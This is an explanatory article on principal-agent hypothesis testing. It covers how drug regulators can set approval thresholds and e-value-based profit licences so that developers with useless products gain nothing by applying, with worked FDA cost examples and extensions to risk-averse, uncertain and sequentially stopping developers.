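# Principal-agent hypothesis testing: approval tests for developers with private information and a profit motive

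## How an approval test changes who applies: the case of drug trials

Principal-agent hypothesis testing is the design of statistical approval rules for cases where the party submitting the evidence knows more than the party judging it and profits from approval. Economists call the party that sets the rule the principal and the party that responds to it the agent. In drug approval, the usual example, the principal is a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agent is a pharmaceutical company that pays for a clinical trial in the hope of selling the drug. The subject combines statistics with contract theory, the part of economics that studies deals between parties with unequal information. The economist Aleksey Tetenov derived its basic result in the 2010s, and Bates, Jordan and colleagues built a general framework around it in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*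 (2024).

A clinical trial typically gives some patients the drug and others an inert placebo, then compares how they fare. Patients differ, so a useless drug sometimes looks good by luck. Statisticians therefore start from a null hypothesis, here that the drug brings no benefit, and compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the actual one if the null hypothesis were true. The regulator approves the drug if the p-value falls below a level it chose beforehand, often 5%. The rule's type I error rate is the probability that it approves a drug that brings no benefit, and its power is the probability that it approves a drug that does. Lowering the level reduces both, though the company can offset the loss of power by paying for a larger trial.

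Before the approval trial, a drug company knows something about whether its drug works. It has laboratory results, small early trials and a stock of abandoned candidates. It uses this private information to choose which drugs to put forward, and its choice depends on how hard the test is to pass. Textbook accounts instead take the drug under test as given and assume that nobody knows whether it works until the data come in.

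### A $10 million trial

Bates and colleagues give the example of a company that can spend $10 million on a trial. The test has a type I error rate of 5% and a power of 80%. The company, unlike the regulator, knows whether its drug works.

Suppose first that approval brings in $100 million and applying costs $10 million. A company with a useless drug (a null agent) has a 5% chance of approval, worth $5 million on average, so it expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. A company whose drug works (an effective agent) expects a net gain of $70 million and applies, so every approved drug is effective.

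Now suppose that approval brings in $1 billion and the test's error rates stay the same. The null agent's 5% chance of approval is worth $50 million, so it expects to gain $40 million and applies. The harm depends on how many such companies there are. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the test approves on average one useless drug (20 × 0.05) for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs are useless.

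Under a stricter test, the null agent no longer applies. If the type I error rate falls to 0.5%, its chance of the $1 billion is worth only $5 million, and it again expects to lose $5 million. But the stricter test also has less power. If the trial's estimate follows a normal distribution, the same trial at the 0.5% level approves an effective drug about 46% of the time instead of 80%. The effective agent still applies, since it expects to gain roughly $450 million, but only a larger trial would restore the lost power.

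### The deterrence condition

Write C for the entry cost, which the agent pays whatever the result, R for the market cap, the most the agent could earn from an approved product, and α for the type I error rate. A null agent that applies expects α × R − C. It cannot expect a profit as long as

α × R ≤ C, or equivalently α ≤ C/R.

In the example, C/R is 10% when approval is worth $100 million and 1% when it is worth $1 billion. The 5% test is therefore too loose to deter null agents when approval is worth $1 billion, and stricter than it needs to be to deter them when approval is worth $100 million. In the $100 million case, a 10% level would still leave null agents with no expected profit, and under the same normal model it would raise the power from 80% to about 89%.

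*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) was the first paper to tie the test level to this ratio. It starts from a puzzle about conventional levels. If the regulator assigns a fixed penalty to each kind of mistake, a 5% level makes sense when approving a bad product is 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one. If the penalty also grows with the size of the mistake, the factor has to be 102. A regulator that has no view on how often products work and guards against the worst case should approve nothing, because in the worst case every candidate is harmful.

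Tetenov shows that this last conclusion fails once the agent decides whether to apply. The regulator's payoff is zero when nobody applies. With α below C/R, null agents stay out, so the regulator's worst expected payoff is zero. No rule can guarantee more than that, so a rule with α below C/R is what statisticians call minimax. The regulator can still approve products that work. Lowering α further gains nothing against null agents, who are already staying out, and reduces approvals of effective products. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, also points out that trying repeatedly does not help null agents, because if one trial loses money on average, so does a series of them. The test works mainly as a deterrent, and if it succeeds, the regulator rarely sees a useless product.

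How well this justifies the C/R level depends on the supply of bad candidates. Tetenov argues that the supply is close to unlimited, since anyone could invent thousands of worthless education reforms and hope that one tests well. A regulator who was more optimistic about the applicants would choose a looser test, accepting a few slightly harmful products in order to approve more good ones. As the assumed share of bad candidates approaches 100%, that regulator's best test converges to the C/R level. It is hard to tell from data which view is right, because developers don't submit the candidates that an existing test deters.

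Bates and colleagues extend the condition from yes-or-no approval to licences, which cap the agent's profit according to the evidence. They also connect the condition to a measure of evidence called the e-value.

### The calculation for the FDA

Bates and colleagues compared three simplified protocols to see whether real drug approval meets the condition. They stress that the FDA follows no fixed formula and has considerable discretion.

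The paper's standard protocol requires two independent trials, each with a p-value below 0.05 on a two-sided test, which counts extreme results in either direction. Only half of the false positives favour the drug, so a placebo passes one trial with probability 0.025 and both with probability 0.025², or 0.000625. The modernized protocol, named after a 1997 statute, requires one trial at the two-sided 0.01 level, which a placebo passes with probability 0.005. In the high-discretion accelerated protocol, the company runs two trials and only one must succeed, so a placebo passes with probability 0.0494. That is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one non-significant trial.

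Bates and colleagues set the entry cost at $50 million. Estimates for Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, vary widely. One study put the median direct cost of a trial at $20 million, while others found averages of $255 million and $291 million. Bates and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure because a company seeking approval for a placebo would prefer small, cheap trials. The middle columns below give their estimates of such a company's expected gain or loss. The last column divides the entry cost by the approval rate to give the profit from approval at which the company would break even on average.

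| Protocol | Chance of approving a placebo | Profit if approved: $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000625 | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| Modernized | 0.005 | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| High-discretion accelerated | 0.0494 | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | about $1 billion |

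The standard protocol deters developers from seeking approval for a placebo at $1 billion and $10 billion, and the modernized protocol does so at $1 billion. The modernized protocol at $10 billion and the accelerated protocol at $1 billion are borderline. In the other four cases, a developer can expect to profit from seeking approval for a placebo.

These figures probably overstate the temptation. Bates and colleagues note that they leave out further evidence the FDA may demand, insurers' reluctance to pay well for a drug with marginal results, lawsuits, and damage to the company's reputation. The figures also assume that the company knows for certain whether its drug works, which few companies do. The break-even points rise in proportion to the trial cost, so if a trial cost $255 million, each would be about five times as high. The $100 billion column is an extreme case, because although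 some drugs have passed that mark in lifetime sales, their profits were lower.

Tetenov's *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) gives a much less strict estimate, that a type I error rate of around 15% is low enough to deter developers of ineffective drugs from an average Phase III trial. In the 2017 lecture, Tetenov showed the calculation, which divides $119.2 million, the average cost of the Phase III trials that companies conducted, by $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug, to get 14.9%. Research spending stands in for average profit because an earlier study had found the two roughly equal. Bates and colleagues assume a trial less than half as expensive and profits ranging from slightly above Tetenov's figure to more than a hundred times as large, so their ratios of cost to profit (C/R) are 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

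The two estimates are compatible, since one is for the average drug and the other is for the most profitable drugs. Tetenov's own figure for a drug in the top tenth by sales is 2.7%. The estimates for profitable drugs seem more relevant to a rule that applies to every drug, because a company with only a placebo can choose which disease it claims to treat. This matters for proposals to loosen the rules. In a 2019 analysis of harms and benefits to patients, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat recommended significance levels from 1% to 30%, depending on the class of drug. Bates and colleagues object that the analysis ignores how looser levels would change what companies submit.

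### What the FDA requires in 2026

The deterrence condition applies as before, but the table's standard protocol no longer describes the FDA's default. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on the drug's mechanism or on related drugs. Makary was then FDA commissioner and Prasad headed its biologics centre, but both have since left. Kimberly Chew and Odette Hauke point out in Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* that the change was to agency practice, not law, since Congress had permitted approval on a single trial in 1997. Before the announcement, most cancer drug approvals were already based on single trials.

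Prasad and Makary themselves report that going from two trials to one raises an inert substance's chance of a false positive from 6 in 10,000 to 250 in 10,000. That rate, 0.025, falls between the table's modernized and accelerated protocols. If the trial costs $50 million, a company testing a placebo would break even when approval brings $2 billion in profit. At $10 billion, its expected gain would be $200 million after paying for the trial. Dropping a trial also makes entry cheaper. If each trial costs $25 million and the company commits to both at the start, the break-even profit falls from $80 billion under the two-trial rule to $1 billion under the one-trial rule. With Prasad and Makary's own range for the cost of a pivotal trial, $30 million to $150 million, the one-trial break-even profit is between $1.2 billion and $6 billion.

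Prasad and Makary defend the new default by arguing that requiring two trials made sense when developers tested inert substances, but that modern developers understand the biology too well to do so. In the deterrence model, however, what developers test depends partly on what the regulator will approve. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development, but do not estimate the mix of null and effective agents that cheaper entry would attract.

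For one trial plus confirmatory evidence to screen out useless drugs as well as two trials do, the confirmatory evidence would have to stop 39 of every 40 useless drugs that pass the trial. Under the FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, the early-phase results that justified starting a trial may be enough confirmation if the trial itself is highly persuasive. A company can therefore have its confirmatory evidence before it pays for the trial. If its useless drug happened to do well early on, the drug's chance of approval is then just its chance of passing the trial, however many other useless drugs the early work weeded out.

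However, the same draft describes a one-sided level of 0.025 as common but warns that in a single trial it may let through too many false positives when the drug was unlikely to work. The FDA says that it may expect a stricter level. At 0.005, the modernized protocol would again be a fair description. There is some precedent for this level in a review of approvals from 2012 to 2016, cited by Bates and colleagues. Excluding cancer and rare-disease drugs, every drug in the review that passed on a single pivotal trial had a p-value below 0.005. But the FDA bases the level on how plausible the drug is, whereas the deterrence condition bases it on the money at stake. European practice appears stricter. According to Chew and Hauke, the European Medicines Agency accepts a single study only if it is "exceptionally compelling", so a drug with a marginal result may be approved in the United States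 but not in Europe.

The approval rate for placebos is harder to state under a second draft, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026). It covers analyses that combine a trial's data with a prior distribution, which summarizes earlier knowledge, to give a probability that the drug works. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) identify three ways the draft sets a criterion for success: calibrating it to a type I error rate, using that probability directly, or weighing the decision's costs and benefits. The deterrence calculation still holds under the first, but under the other two a placebo's chance of approval depends on the prior.

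Suppose an earlier trial of the same size estimated the drug's effect at two standard errors above zero, and the company may count those data in full. If the regulator approves whenever the probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%, a placebo with that earlier result passes the new trial about 22% of the time, so a $50 million trial breaks even if approval would bring roughly $230 million in profit. The FDA would have a chance to catch this before the trial, when companies should justify their priors and show, often by simulation, how the design would perform (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*).

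## Profit licences built from e-values

Under a yes-or-no approval rule, a drug that barely passes its trial can earn as much as one that passes by a wide margin. Bates and colleagues let the permitted profit vary with the evidence instead. Their statistical contract works as follows:

1. The principal posts a menu of licences. Each licence is a function f that gives, for every possible trial result, the most profit the agent may make.
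2. The agent, which knows whether its product works, picks one licence or walks away.
3. If it picks one, it pays the entry cost C.
4. The trial produces data Z.
5. The agent may earn at most f(Z).

The agent commits to a licence f before it sees the data Z, so it cannot choose the licence that suits the results. An ordinary approval test is a menu with a single licence, which allows the full market cap R if the p-value is below α and nothing otherwise. Drug approval is the leading example, but *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) also mentions venture funding and the platforms on which technology companies test new features.

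### Why the licences are e-values

A contract is incentive-aligned if no null agent can expect a profit, whichever licence it picks. An e-value is a nonnegative function of the data whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the product fails the requirement. The two definitions differ only by a factor of C. E₀ denotes the expected value under any distribution of the data that a failing product could produce.

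- If f/C is an e-value for every licence f on the menu, then E₀[f(Z)] = C × E₀[f(Z)/C] ≤ C, so the contract is incentive-aligned.
- If the contract is incentive-aligned, then E₀[f(Z)/C] ≤ C/C = 1 for every f, and f/C is nonnegative because f is, so f/C is an e-value.

This argument proves Bates and colleagues' Proposition 1. For the ordinary approval test, the proposition reduces to the deterrence condition α ≤ C/R.

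Large e-values, like small p-values, are evidence that a product works. A failing product's e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 50 or more at most 2% of the time. The contract caps the agent's profit at the e-value times the entry cost, so an e-value of 50 allows a profit of up to 50 times that cost. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the agent's expected net payoff as C × (E[e-value] − 1), where C is the entry cost. This is zero or less for a null agent.

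A licence inversely proportional to the p-value, an example in Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025), fails this test. For a useless drug, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average of 1/p over that range is infinite, so the licence would attract many null agents. A licence of C/(2√p) is safe, because its average for a useless drug is exactly C. If the trial costs $50 million, a p-value of 0.25 lets the company earn back its costs, 0.05 allows about $112 million, and 0.0001 allows $2.5 billion.

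### Why the principal should deter every null agent

The principal doesn't know the mix of null and effective agents, so Bates and colleagues judge a menu by the principal's expected utility under the worst possible mix. They set this utility at zero when an agent stays out. Licensing an effective agent never hurts the principal, and a larger licence is at least as good as a smaller one, though the total benefit is bounded. Any licence that lets a null agent profit harms the principal.

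A menu is maximin optimal, meaning no other menu has a better worst case, if and only if it is incentive-aligned (Theorem 1). This extends Tetenov's result from pass-or-fail tests to all menus of licences.

Half of the proof follows Tetenov's argument. No menu can guarantee more than zero, because every agent might be null, and an incentive-aligned menu guarantees zero by keeping null agents out.

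Now take a menu that is not incentive-aligned. At least one type of null agent expects a profit and enters, and the principal loses some average amount b on each. Suppose that a share π of all agents are of this type and that the rest are effective, each worth at most a. The principal's expected utility per agent is then at most

(1 − π) × a − π × b.

As π approaches 1, this total approaches −b. For any a, a large enough share of null agents makes the total negative, so the menu's worst case is below zero.

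A guarantee of zero is weak, however, because any menu that nobody accepts also achieves it, such as an empty menu or one whose licences never allow any profit. Theorem 1 rules out menus that attract null agents, but it does not distinguish useful menus from these. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) addresses the same problem for rules that test several treatments at once. Many such rules are maximin optimal, so the paper also requires that a researcher whose treatments all do good has some experiment available that does not lose money on average.

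### Choosing among the menus that deter

Bates and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if the principal's utility from an effective product rises linearly with the licence, the best incentive-aligned menu for any mix of agents is the largest one, which offers C times every e-value. Only effective agents enter, and each picks the licence with the highest expected value. Because the principal's utility is linear, that licence is also the best one on the menu for the principal. Adding licences cannot lower the highest expected value, and by Proposition 1 the menu of all rescaled e-values contains every licence that an incentive-aligned contract could offer.

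Linear utility is a reasonable approximation if a drug's profit grows with the number of patients it helps, but less so if the profit comes from a high price. A company that cares only about average profit would also give up a guaranteed licence of 10C for a 25% chance of 50C, while a regulator might prefer that the drug reach some patients for sure. Without assuming linearity, Bates and colleagues prove a weaker result (Proposition 3), that the full menu still attracts the most effective agents and gives them the highest expected licences.

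The regulator doesn't have to write out the full menu, which is infinite. The company proposes a licence, and the regulator checks that it is a rescaled e-value. The check has to cover every way a product could fail, including ones that contradict what the company says about its own data. In an example from Ramdas, the company reports the effect it expects and the variance of its results, and the regulator builds the licence from those two numbers. If the company claims an effect of 1 and a variance of 1 when the true variance is 2, a useless product has an average e-value of about 1.65, so the company could expect a 65% return on a placebo.

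Both theorems also rely on the convention that a null agent stays out if it expects exactly zero profit. The constant 1 is a valid e-value, so the full menu includes the licence f = C, which lets a company earn back its costs whatever the trial shows. A null agent that took this licence would break even, so any small side benefit, such as publicity, could lead it to take the licence and bring a useless product to market. The principal could avoid relying on the convention by cutting every licence by 1%, so that null agents would expect to lose money. However, this would also deter effective agents that expected to gain less than about 1%.

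### The licence an agent picks

Suppose the agent cannot earn more than R, however generous its licence. It then has no use for a licence above R, so f/R is a number between 0 and 1 that works like a probability of approval. An agent whose product works wants to maximise the average of f/R, and the contract limits this average to C/R when the product doesn't work. This is the standard problem of finding the most powerful test with a type I error rate of C/R.

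Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved that problem in 1933 for the case in which the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution. The best test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if the product works than if it doesn't. The product passes if this ratio exceeds a threshold, set so that a null product passes with probability C/R. By Bates and colleagues' Proposition 4, the agent's best licence therefore allows R if the product passes and nothing if it fails. Although the menu was designed to allow graded rewards, a profit-maximizing agent ends up picking a yes-or-no test and choosing its level.

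The regulator therefore does not need to know R. In this example, a company whose drug works and could earn $1 billion runs the $10 million trial from the earlier example, which has 80% power at the 5% level. The table compares three all-or-nothing licences that the company could request.

| Profit allowed on passing | Type I error rate (C/R) | Power | Expected earnings before trial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
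| $100 million | 10% | 89% | $89 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | 56% | $564 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 27% | $273 million |

The company does best by requesting a licence that matches its true market. If it asks for less, it passes more often but gives up most of its sales. If it asks for more, it faces a stricter test for permission it cannot use. However, the regulator must know C. A company that spends $50 million but persuades the regulator it spent $100 million doubles every licence on the menu, and a null agent can then expect to double its money.

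The choice of licence reveals much less about the product. With normally distributed data, the most powerful test is the same for every positive effect, so companies with weak and strong drugs request the same licence if their markets are equal. Offering only likelihood-ratio licences with no market cap would reward exaggeration. Ramdas shows that when the variance is 1, a product with true effect μ whose maker claims an effect of m has an expected e-value of exp(mμ), which rises with m. If the true effect is 1, an honest claim brings in 2.7C on average and a claim of 3 brings in 20C, mostly through rare, enormous payouts. Ramdas constructs other menus on which the truthful report is the agent's best choice, though the basic versions always pay less than 2C.

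### A worked example

Bates and colleagues compare the full menu with a fixed 5% test in a simple case. The trial yields one number, normally distributed with variance 1, whose mean is 0 for a useless drug and 1 for an effective one. An agent offered the full menu chooses a test at level C/R.

| | R = 5C | R = 50C |
|---|---|---|
| Level chosen from the full menu | 20% | 2% |
| Power at that level | 56% | 15% |
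| Power of the 5% test | 26% | 26% |
| Null agent's expected earnings under the 5% test | 0.25C | 2.5C |

When the market is small, null agents stay out under both rules, and the full menu approves more than twice as many effective drugs as the 5% test, so it is better whatever the mix of candidates. When the market is large, a null agent that pays C to take the 5% test expects to earn 2.5C. The full menu keeps null agents out but approves an effective drug only 15% of the time.

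Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many candidates are useless. Bates and colleagues take their values for harm and benefit from the 2019 analysis by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat. For a severe disease, approving an effective drug does ten times as much good as approving a useless one does harm. For a mild disease, the good is only four-sevenths of the harm. With these values and R at 50C, the full menu beats the 5% test only if more than about 96% of candidates for the severe disease are useless, or more than about 56% for the mild one. A regulator confident that one candidate in ten works would therefore do better with the 5% test for the severe disease, even though that test gives null agents an incentive to apply.

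### Does a profit cap punish good products?

The FDA does not cap profits, and a licence that does might seem unfair to the maker of a good drug that had a mediocre trial. The cap makes little difference to an agent that picks the all-or-nothing licence, because the agent may earn everything the market offers if its drug passes. It still risks failing the trial, as it would under any approval test.

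The cap in a graded licence could limit the developer's profit, but Bates and colleagues reply that an effective product can usually produce enough evidence to raise the cap above that profit. E-values from independent patients multiply, so an effective drug's combined e-value tends to grow exponentially with the size of the trial. Suppose that each patient's result z has a variance of 1 and that the drug, if it works, has a true effect of 0.2. A suitable e-value for one patient is then exp(0.2z − 0.02). If the drug works, the logarithm of this e-value averages 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the logarithm of the combined e-value rises by about 0.02 per patient and reaches log 50, or 3.91, after about 196 patients. If the drug is useless, the logarithm falls by about 0.02 per patient, and the typical combined e-value after 196 patients is about 1/50.

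"Typically" here means in half of all trials. For a 90% chance of reaching 50, the company would need about 475 patients. The all-or-nothing licence is more efficient, since a test at the 2% level has 77% power with 196 patients and 90% with about 280. In either case, the number of patients needed grows much more slowly than the market. Multiplying R by ten, from 50C to 500C, adds about 115 patients to the 196.

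The reply is weaker for small effects and rare diseases. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples the number of patients needed, to about 780, and some diseases have too few patients to recruit that many. The company's entry cost also rises with the sample size, because the company pays for the trial.

### Agents that dislike risk

So far the agent has cared only about its average profit. Most companies are somewhat risk-averse, according to evidence that Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, cite. Economists represent this with a concave utility function ν, under which each further dollar adds less than the one before. Set ν(0) = 0 for an agent that stays out. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so for a null agent

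E₀[ν(f(Z) − C)] ≤ ν(E₀[f(Z)] − C) ≤ ν(0) = 0.

A risk-averse null agent therefore declines any incentive-aligned contract. The regulator does not need to know how risk-averse the agent is because, as Chugg and colleagues point out, the deterrence condition does not depend on the agent's utility.

Bates and colleagues warn that some effective agents may stay out too. In the worked example with R at 50C, the all-or-nothing licence gives an effective agent an expected profit of about 6.3C, but the agent loses its C about 85% of the time. A small company with total wealth of 2C and logarithmic utility values every doubling of its wealth equally. It would find applying as good as having 1.8C for certain, so it keeps its 2C and does not apply.

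This company would not apply if the regulator offered only that test, but it would accept another licence from the full menu. One valid licence allows 1.5C if the trial result is positive and 0.5C if it is negative. A useless drug gets each result half the time and breaks even on average. An effective drug gets a positive result 84% of the time, and the company values this gamble at 2.3C, so it applies. Almost any risk-averse agent with an effective product can find a licence like this by starting from f = C and adding a bet so small that its risk aversion hardly matters. The drawbacks are that the drug's permitted sales are much smaller and that the company may sell a little of it even after a negative result.

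Jensen's inequality does not protect against agents who like risk. The owners of a nearly bankrupt company may accept a bet that loses money on average, because their creditors would bear most of the loss, so an incentive-aligned contract might not stop them from testing a placebo.

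## Developers who are unsure, choose their sample size or stop early

The basic model assumes that the agent knows whether its product works, runs a trial of fixed size and looks at the results once. In practice, developers rarely know for sure whether their product works, and they have a say in how many patients to recruit, when to stop and what to claim. The deterrence condition α ≤ C/R still matters in all these cases, but it guarantees less than in the basic model.

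### Developers who are unsure whether their product works

A company that starts a Phase III trial usually has in mind a probability q that the drug is useless. The level of the test is t. If the company cares only about average profit, it applies only when its chance of approval is at least C/R. An application is therefore evidence about q. The regulator could not get this evidence by asking, because a company with a doubtful drug has no reason to answer honestly.

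Three steps turn this into a limit on the Bayes false discovery rate, the probability that an approved product in fact fails the requirement:

1. A useless drug passes with probability at most t and an effective one with probability at most 1, so the company's chance of approval is at most qt + (1 − q).
2. The company applies only if that chance is at least C/R. Rearranging gives q ≤ (1 − C/R) / (1 − t).
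3. The Bayes false discovery rate is the chance that the drug is useless and passes (at most qt) divided by the chance of approval (at least C/R). With the limit on q from step 2, it is at most t(1 − C/R) / ((1 − t)C/R).

This is Shi and colleagues' bound for risk-neutral agents when the regulator does not know the test's power. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) had proved a slightly looser bound, tR/C, without using step 2. The table compares the two bounds when C/R is 10%.

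| Test level t | Highest q at which a company might apply | Looser bound (tR/C) | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2.5% | 92.3% | 25% | 23% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 50% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the earlier example of a $10 million trial and a $100 million market, the 5% test kept out every company that knew its drug was useless, so all approved drugs worked. If companies are unsure whether their drugs work, up to 47% of the drugs that pass the same test could be useless. This bound rises to 100% at t = C/R, where the test only just deters companies that know their drug is useless, so it no longer limits the share of approved drugs that are useless.

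The bound describes the worst case, and the actual rate can be far lower. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. One company in a hundred has a drug with an 80% chance of working, and the other 99 know that theirs are useless. At a significance level just under 1%, only the promising companies apply, and about 3% of approvals are false. At 1%, the others apply too, and about 93% of approvals are false. Such a jump is a real concern because bad candidates are plentiful. By one estimate, companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches Phase III.

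Knowing the power of the test lowers the bound only slightly. If the power is 80%, the bound at the 5% level falls from 47.4% to 46.7%. Shi and colleagues prove that the known-power bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about the applicants, because for any list of levels, some mix of companies comes arbitrarily close to the bound at every level on the list.

Bates and colleagues also prove their bound without mentioning beliefs. If a group of companies facing the same C and R does not lose money overall in expectation, the test must approve at least a share C/R of its drugs on average. Expected false approvals are at most a share t of the drugs, so the false discovery rate, their share of expected approvals, is at most tR/C.

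The paper uses this to derive a rule of thumb for drug trials, a significance level of about C/4R, which limits false approvals to 25%. The 25% reflects a judgement that rejecting effective drugs does a lot of harm. For a $50 million trial (C) and a $1 billion market (R), the level would be 1.25%. The argument relies on drug companies staying in business, which suggests that they do not systematically lose money on trials. That seems reasonable for the industry as a whole, but a company could lose money on one class of drugs and earn it back on another.

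Whether the regulator should set the level below C/R depends on what it values. Shi and colleagues assume that it gains a fixed amount from each effective approval and loses a fixed amount from each useless one. If the two amounts are equal, its worst-case payoff stays at zero only if the false discovery rate can never exceed 50%. When C/R is 10%, a level of 5.3% is strict enough to ensure this. Tetenov had found that C/R remains optimal when developers are unsure, but only by assuming, roughly, that the regulator's benefit grows with the size of the drug's effect.

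Risk aversion lowers the bound on the false discovery rate, because a cautious company needs a better chance of approval before it applies. If the market is worth 10C, the small company from the previous section, with wealth of 2C and logarithmic utility, applies only if its chance of approval is at least 29%, whereas a risk-neutral company would apply at 10%. For a test at the 5% level, the bound drops from 47% to 13%.

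The effect is smaller for large firms. Shi and colleagues consider a company with $5 billion that can run a $200 million trial. An effective drug would earn $25 billion after approval and a useless one $800 million, since doctors and insurers would presumably lose interest in it. With a single trial that a placebo passes 0.5% of the time, the bound is 39% for a risk-neutral company, 30% for a slightly risk-averse one and 23% for a highly risk-averse one. The looser bound, which ignores the difference in earnings, is 62.5%. If a useless drug also earned $25 billion, the tighter bound would be 62.3%, so nearly all of the drop to 39% comes from the $800 million assumption.

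To use these lower figures, the regulator has to know how risk-averse the applicants are, which plain deterrence does not require. If it underestimates their risk aversion, it may set a test so strict that nobody applies, while overestimating it means the regulator approves more useless drugs than it intended.

A regulator could also design a menu from which companies with different values of q pick different contracts. Shi, Wainwright and Bates built such menus in a 2025 paper. According to Ramdas, in a model with two possible states of the world, these menus let the regulator test as well as if it knew q.

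### Developers who choose the sample size

Companies pay for each patient in a trial, so changing the approval test can change how many they enrol. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a company that knows exactly how often its drug works. The company pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient, and it picks the number of patients that maximises its expected profit. The regulator approves the drug if it does significantly better than a baseline, such as an existing treatment. The model assumes that the regulator knows how quality is distributed across all candidate drugs, but not the quality of any one drug.

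A drug that is worse than the baseline is less likely to pass a larger trial, so its maker runs the smallest trial allowed. A drug as good as the baseline passes with probability t whatever the size of the trial, so its maker also runs the smallest one. That maker breaks even when t equals C/R, where C is now the cost of the smallest trial allowed. Hossain and colleagues call this value of t the critical threshold.

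The regulator's errors behave simply on either side of this threshold:

- Below it, no company with a substandard drug applies, so there are no false approvals. Raising the level reduces the share of effective drugs that miss out, whether because they fail the test or because their makers never apply.
- Above it, substandard drugs start to come in. Raising the level further increases false approvals and continues to reduce the share of effective drugs that miss out.

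A regulator in this model should therefore never set a level below the critical threshold, however much it dislikes false approvals. It needs the distribution of quality only to decide how far above the threshold to go. The advice for unsure companies is the opposite, because companies in this model know their drug's quality exactly. A level just under C/R therefore already eliminates false approvals, and a stricter one only keeps out good drugs.

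The regulator could easily misread its records after loosening the test, because makers of slightly effective drugs begin to apply and their drugs often fail. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, the baseline success rate is 50% and candidates average about 53%. As the test gets looser, the failure rate rises among effective drugs that take it, even though more effective drugs win approval overall.

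The paper compares the critical threshold with public data on three categories of drug. The last column below shows the revenue at which a 5% level would be the critical threshold, which is the median fixed cost divided by 5%, leaving out the cost of patients.

| Category | Fixed cost: median (range) | Cost per patient | Revenue if approved | Revenue that fits a 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | $648 million ($150 million to $1 billion) | about $130,000 | $1.5 billion to $50 billion | $13 billion |
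| Cardiovascular | $141 million ($74 million to $183 million) | about $130,000 | $1 billion to $10 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Vaccines | $886 million ($100 million to $1 billion) | $50,000 | $6.9 billion to $36.9 billion | $17.7 billion |

Hossain and colleagues put typical revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion over the life of an oncology drug and about $3.5 billion for a cardiovascular drug. They conclude that the conventional 5% level is about right for the median drug in each category, but suggest looser tests for less profitable drugs, such as those for rare diseases. For an oncology drug that would earn $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%.

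The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The fixed costs include research and development, much of which a company has already spent by the time it knows whether its drug works. If the only remaining cost is a $50 million trial and the drug would earn $13 billion, C/R is 0.4%. The 5% level also describes the FDA's rules poorly. Under the former two-trial standard, a placebo's chance of approval was 0.0625%, 80 times lower.

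### Developers who stop when the results look good

A company that could keep adding patients until its p-value fell below 5% would win approval for any useless drug, because random fluctuations eventually bring the p-value below 5%. Computing a fresh e-value at each sample size can fail in the same way. For a useless drug, each e-value averages at most 1 at its fixed sample size, but the company can stop when chance has made one large. The regulator needs an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the company chooses to stop.

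Chugg and colleagues use an e-process that works like a series of bets. Suppose each patient either recovers or does not, and a drug fails the requirement if its success rate is 50% or less. Before each result, the company chooses a stake. With a stake of 0.8, a success multiplies the evidence by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.6. At a success rate of 50%, these multipliers average 1, so the company cannot raise the expected evidence above 1 by choosing when to stop. At a success rate of 70%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.08 per patient on average, and the evidence typically reaches 8 after about 25 patients.

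In the sequential contract, the company pays C once, at the start, and may stop after any result. The regulator can also commit to its own stopping rule, for example because its budget is limited. There are two ways to pay out the licence.

With deferred rewards, the company receives its licence when the trial ends. The contract is incentive-aligned if and only if every licence, divided by C, is an e-process. This extends the e-value result for single trials.

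With incremental rewards, the company may start selling to part of the market while the trial is still running. The regulator cannot take back profits already earned, so the total it allows must never fall, even when the evidence weakens. Allowing *C* times the highest evidence so far would be too generous. A useless drug can reach an evidence level of *a* with probability as high as 1/*a*, and if the probability is that high for every *a*, the expected value of the highest evidence is infinite.

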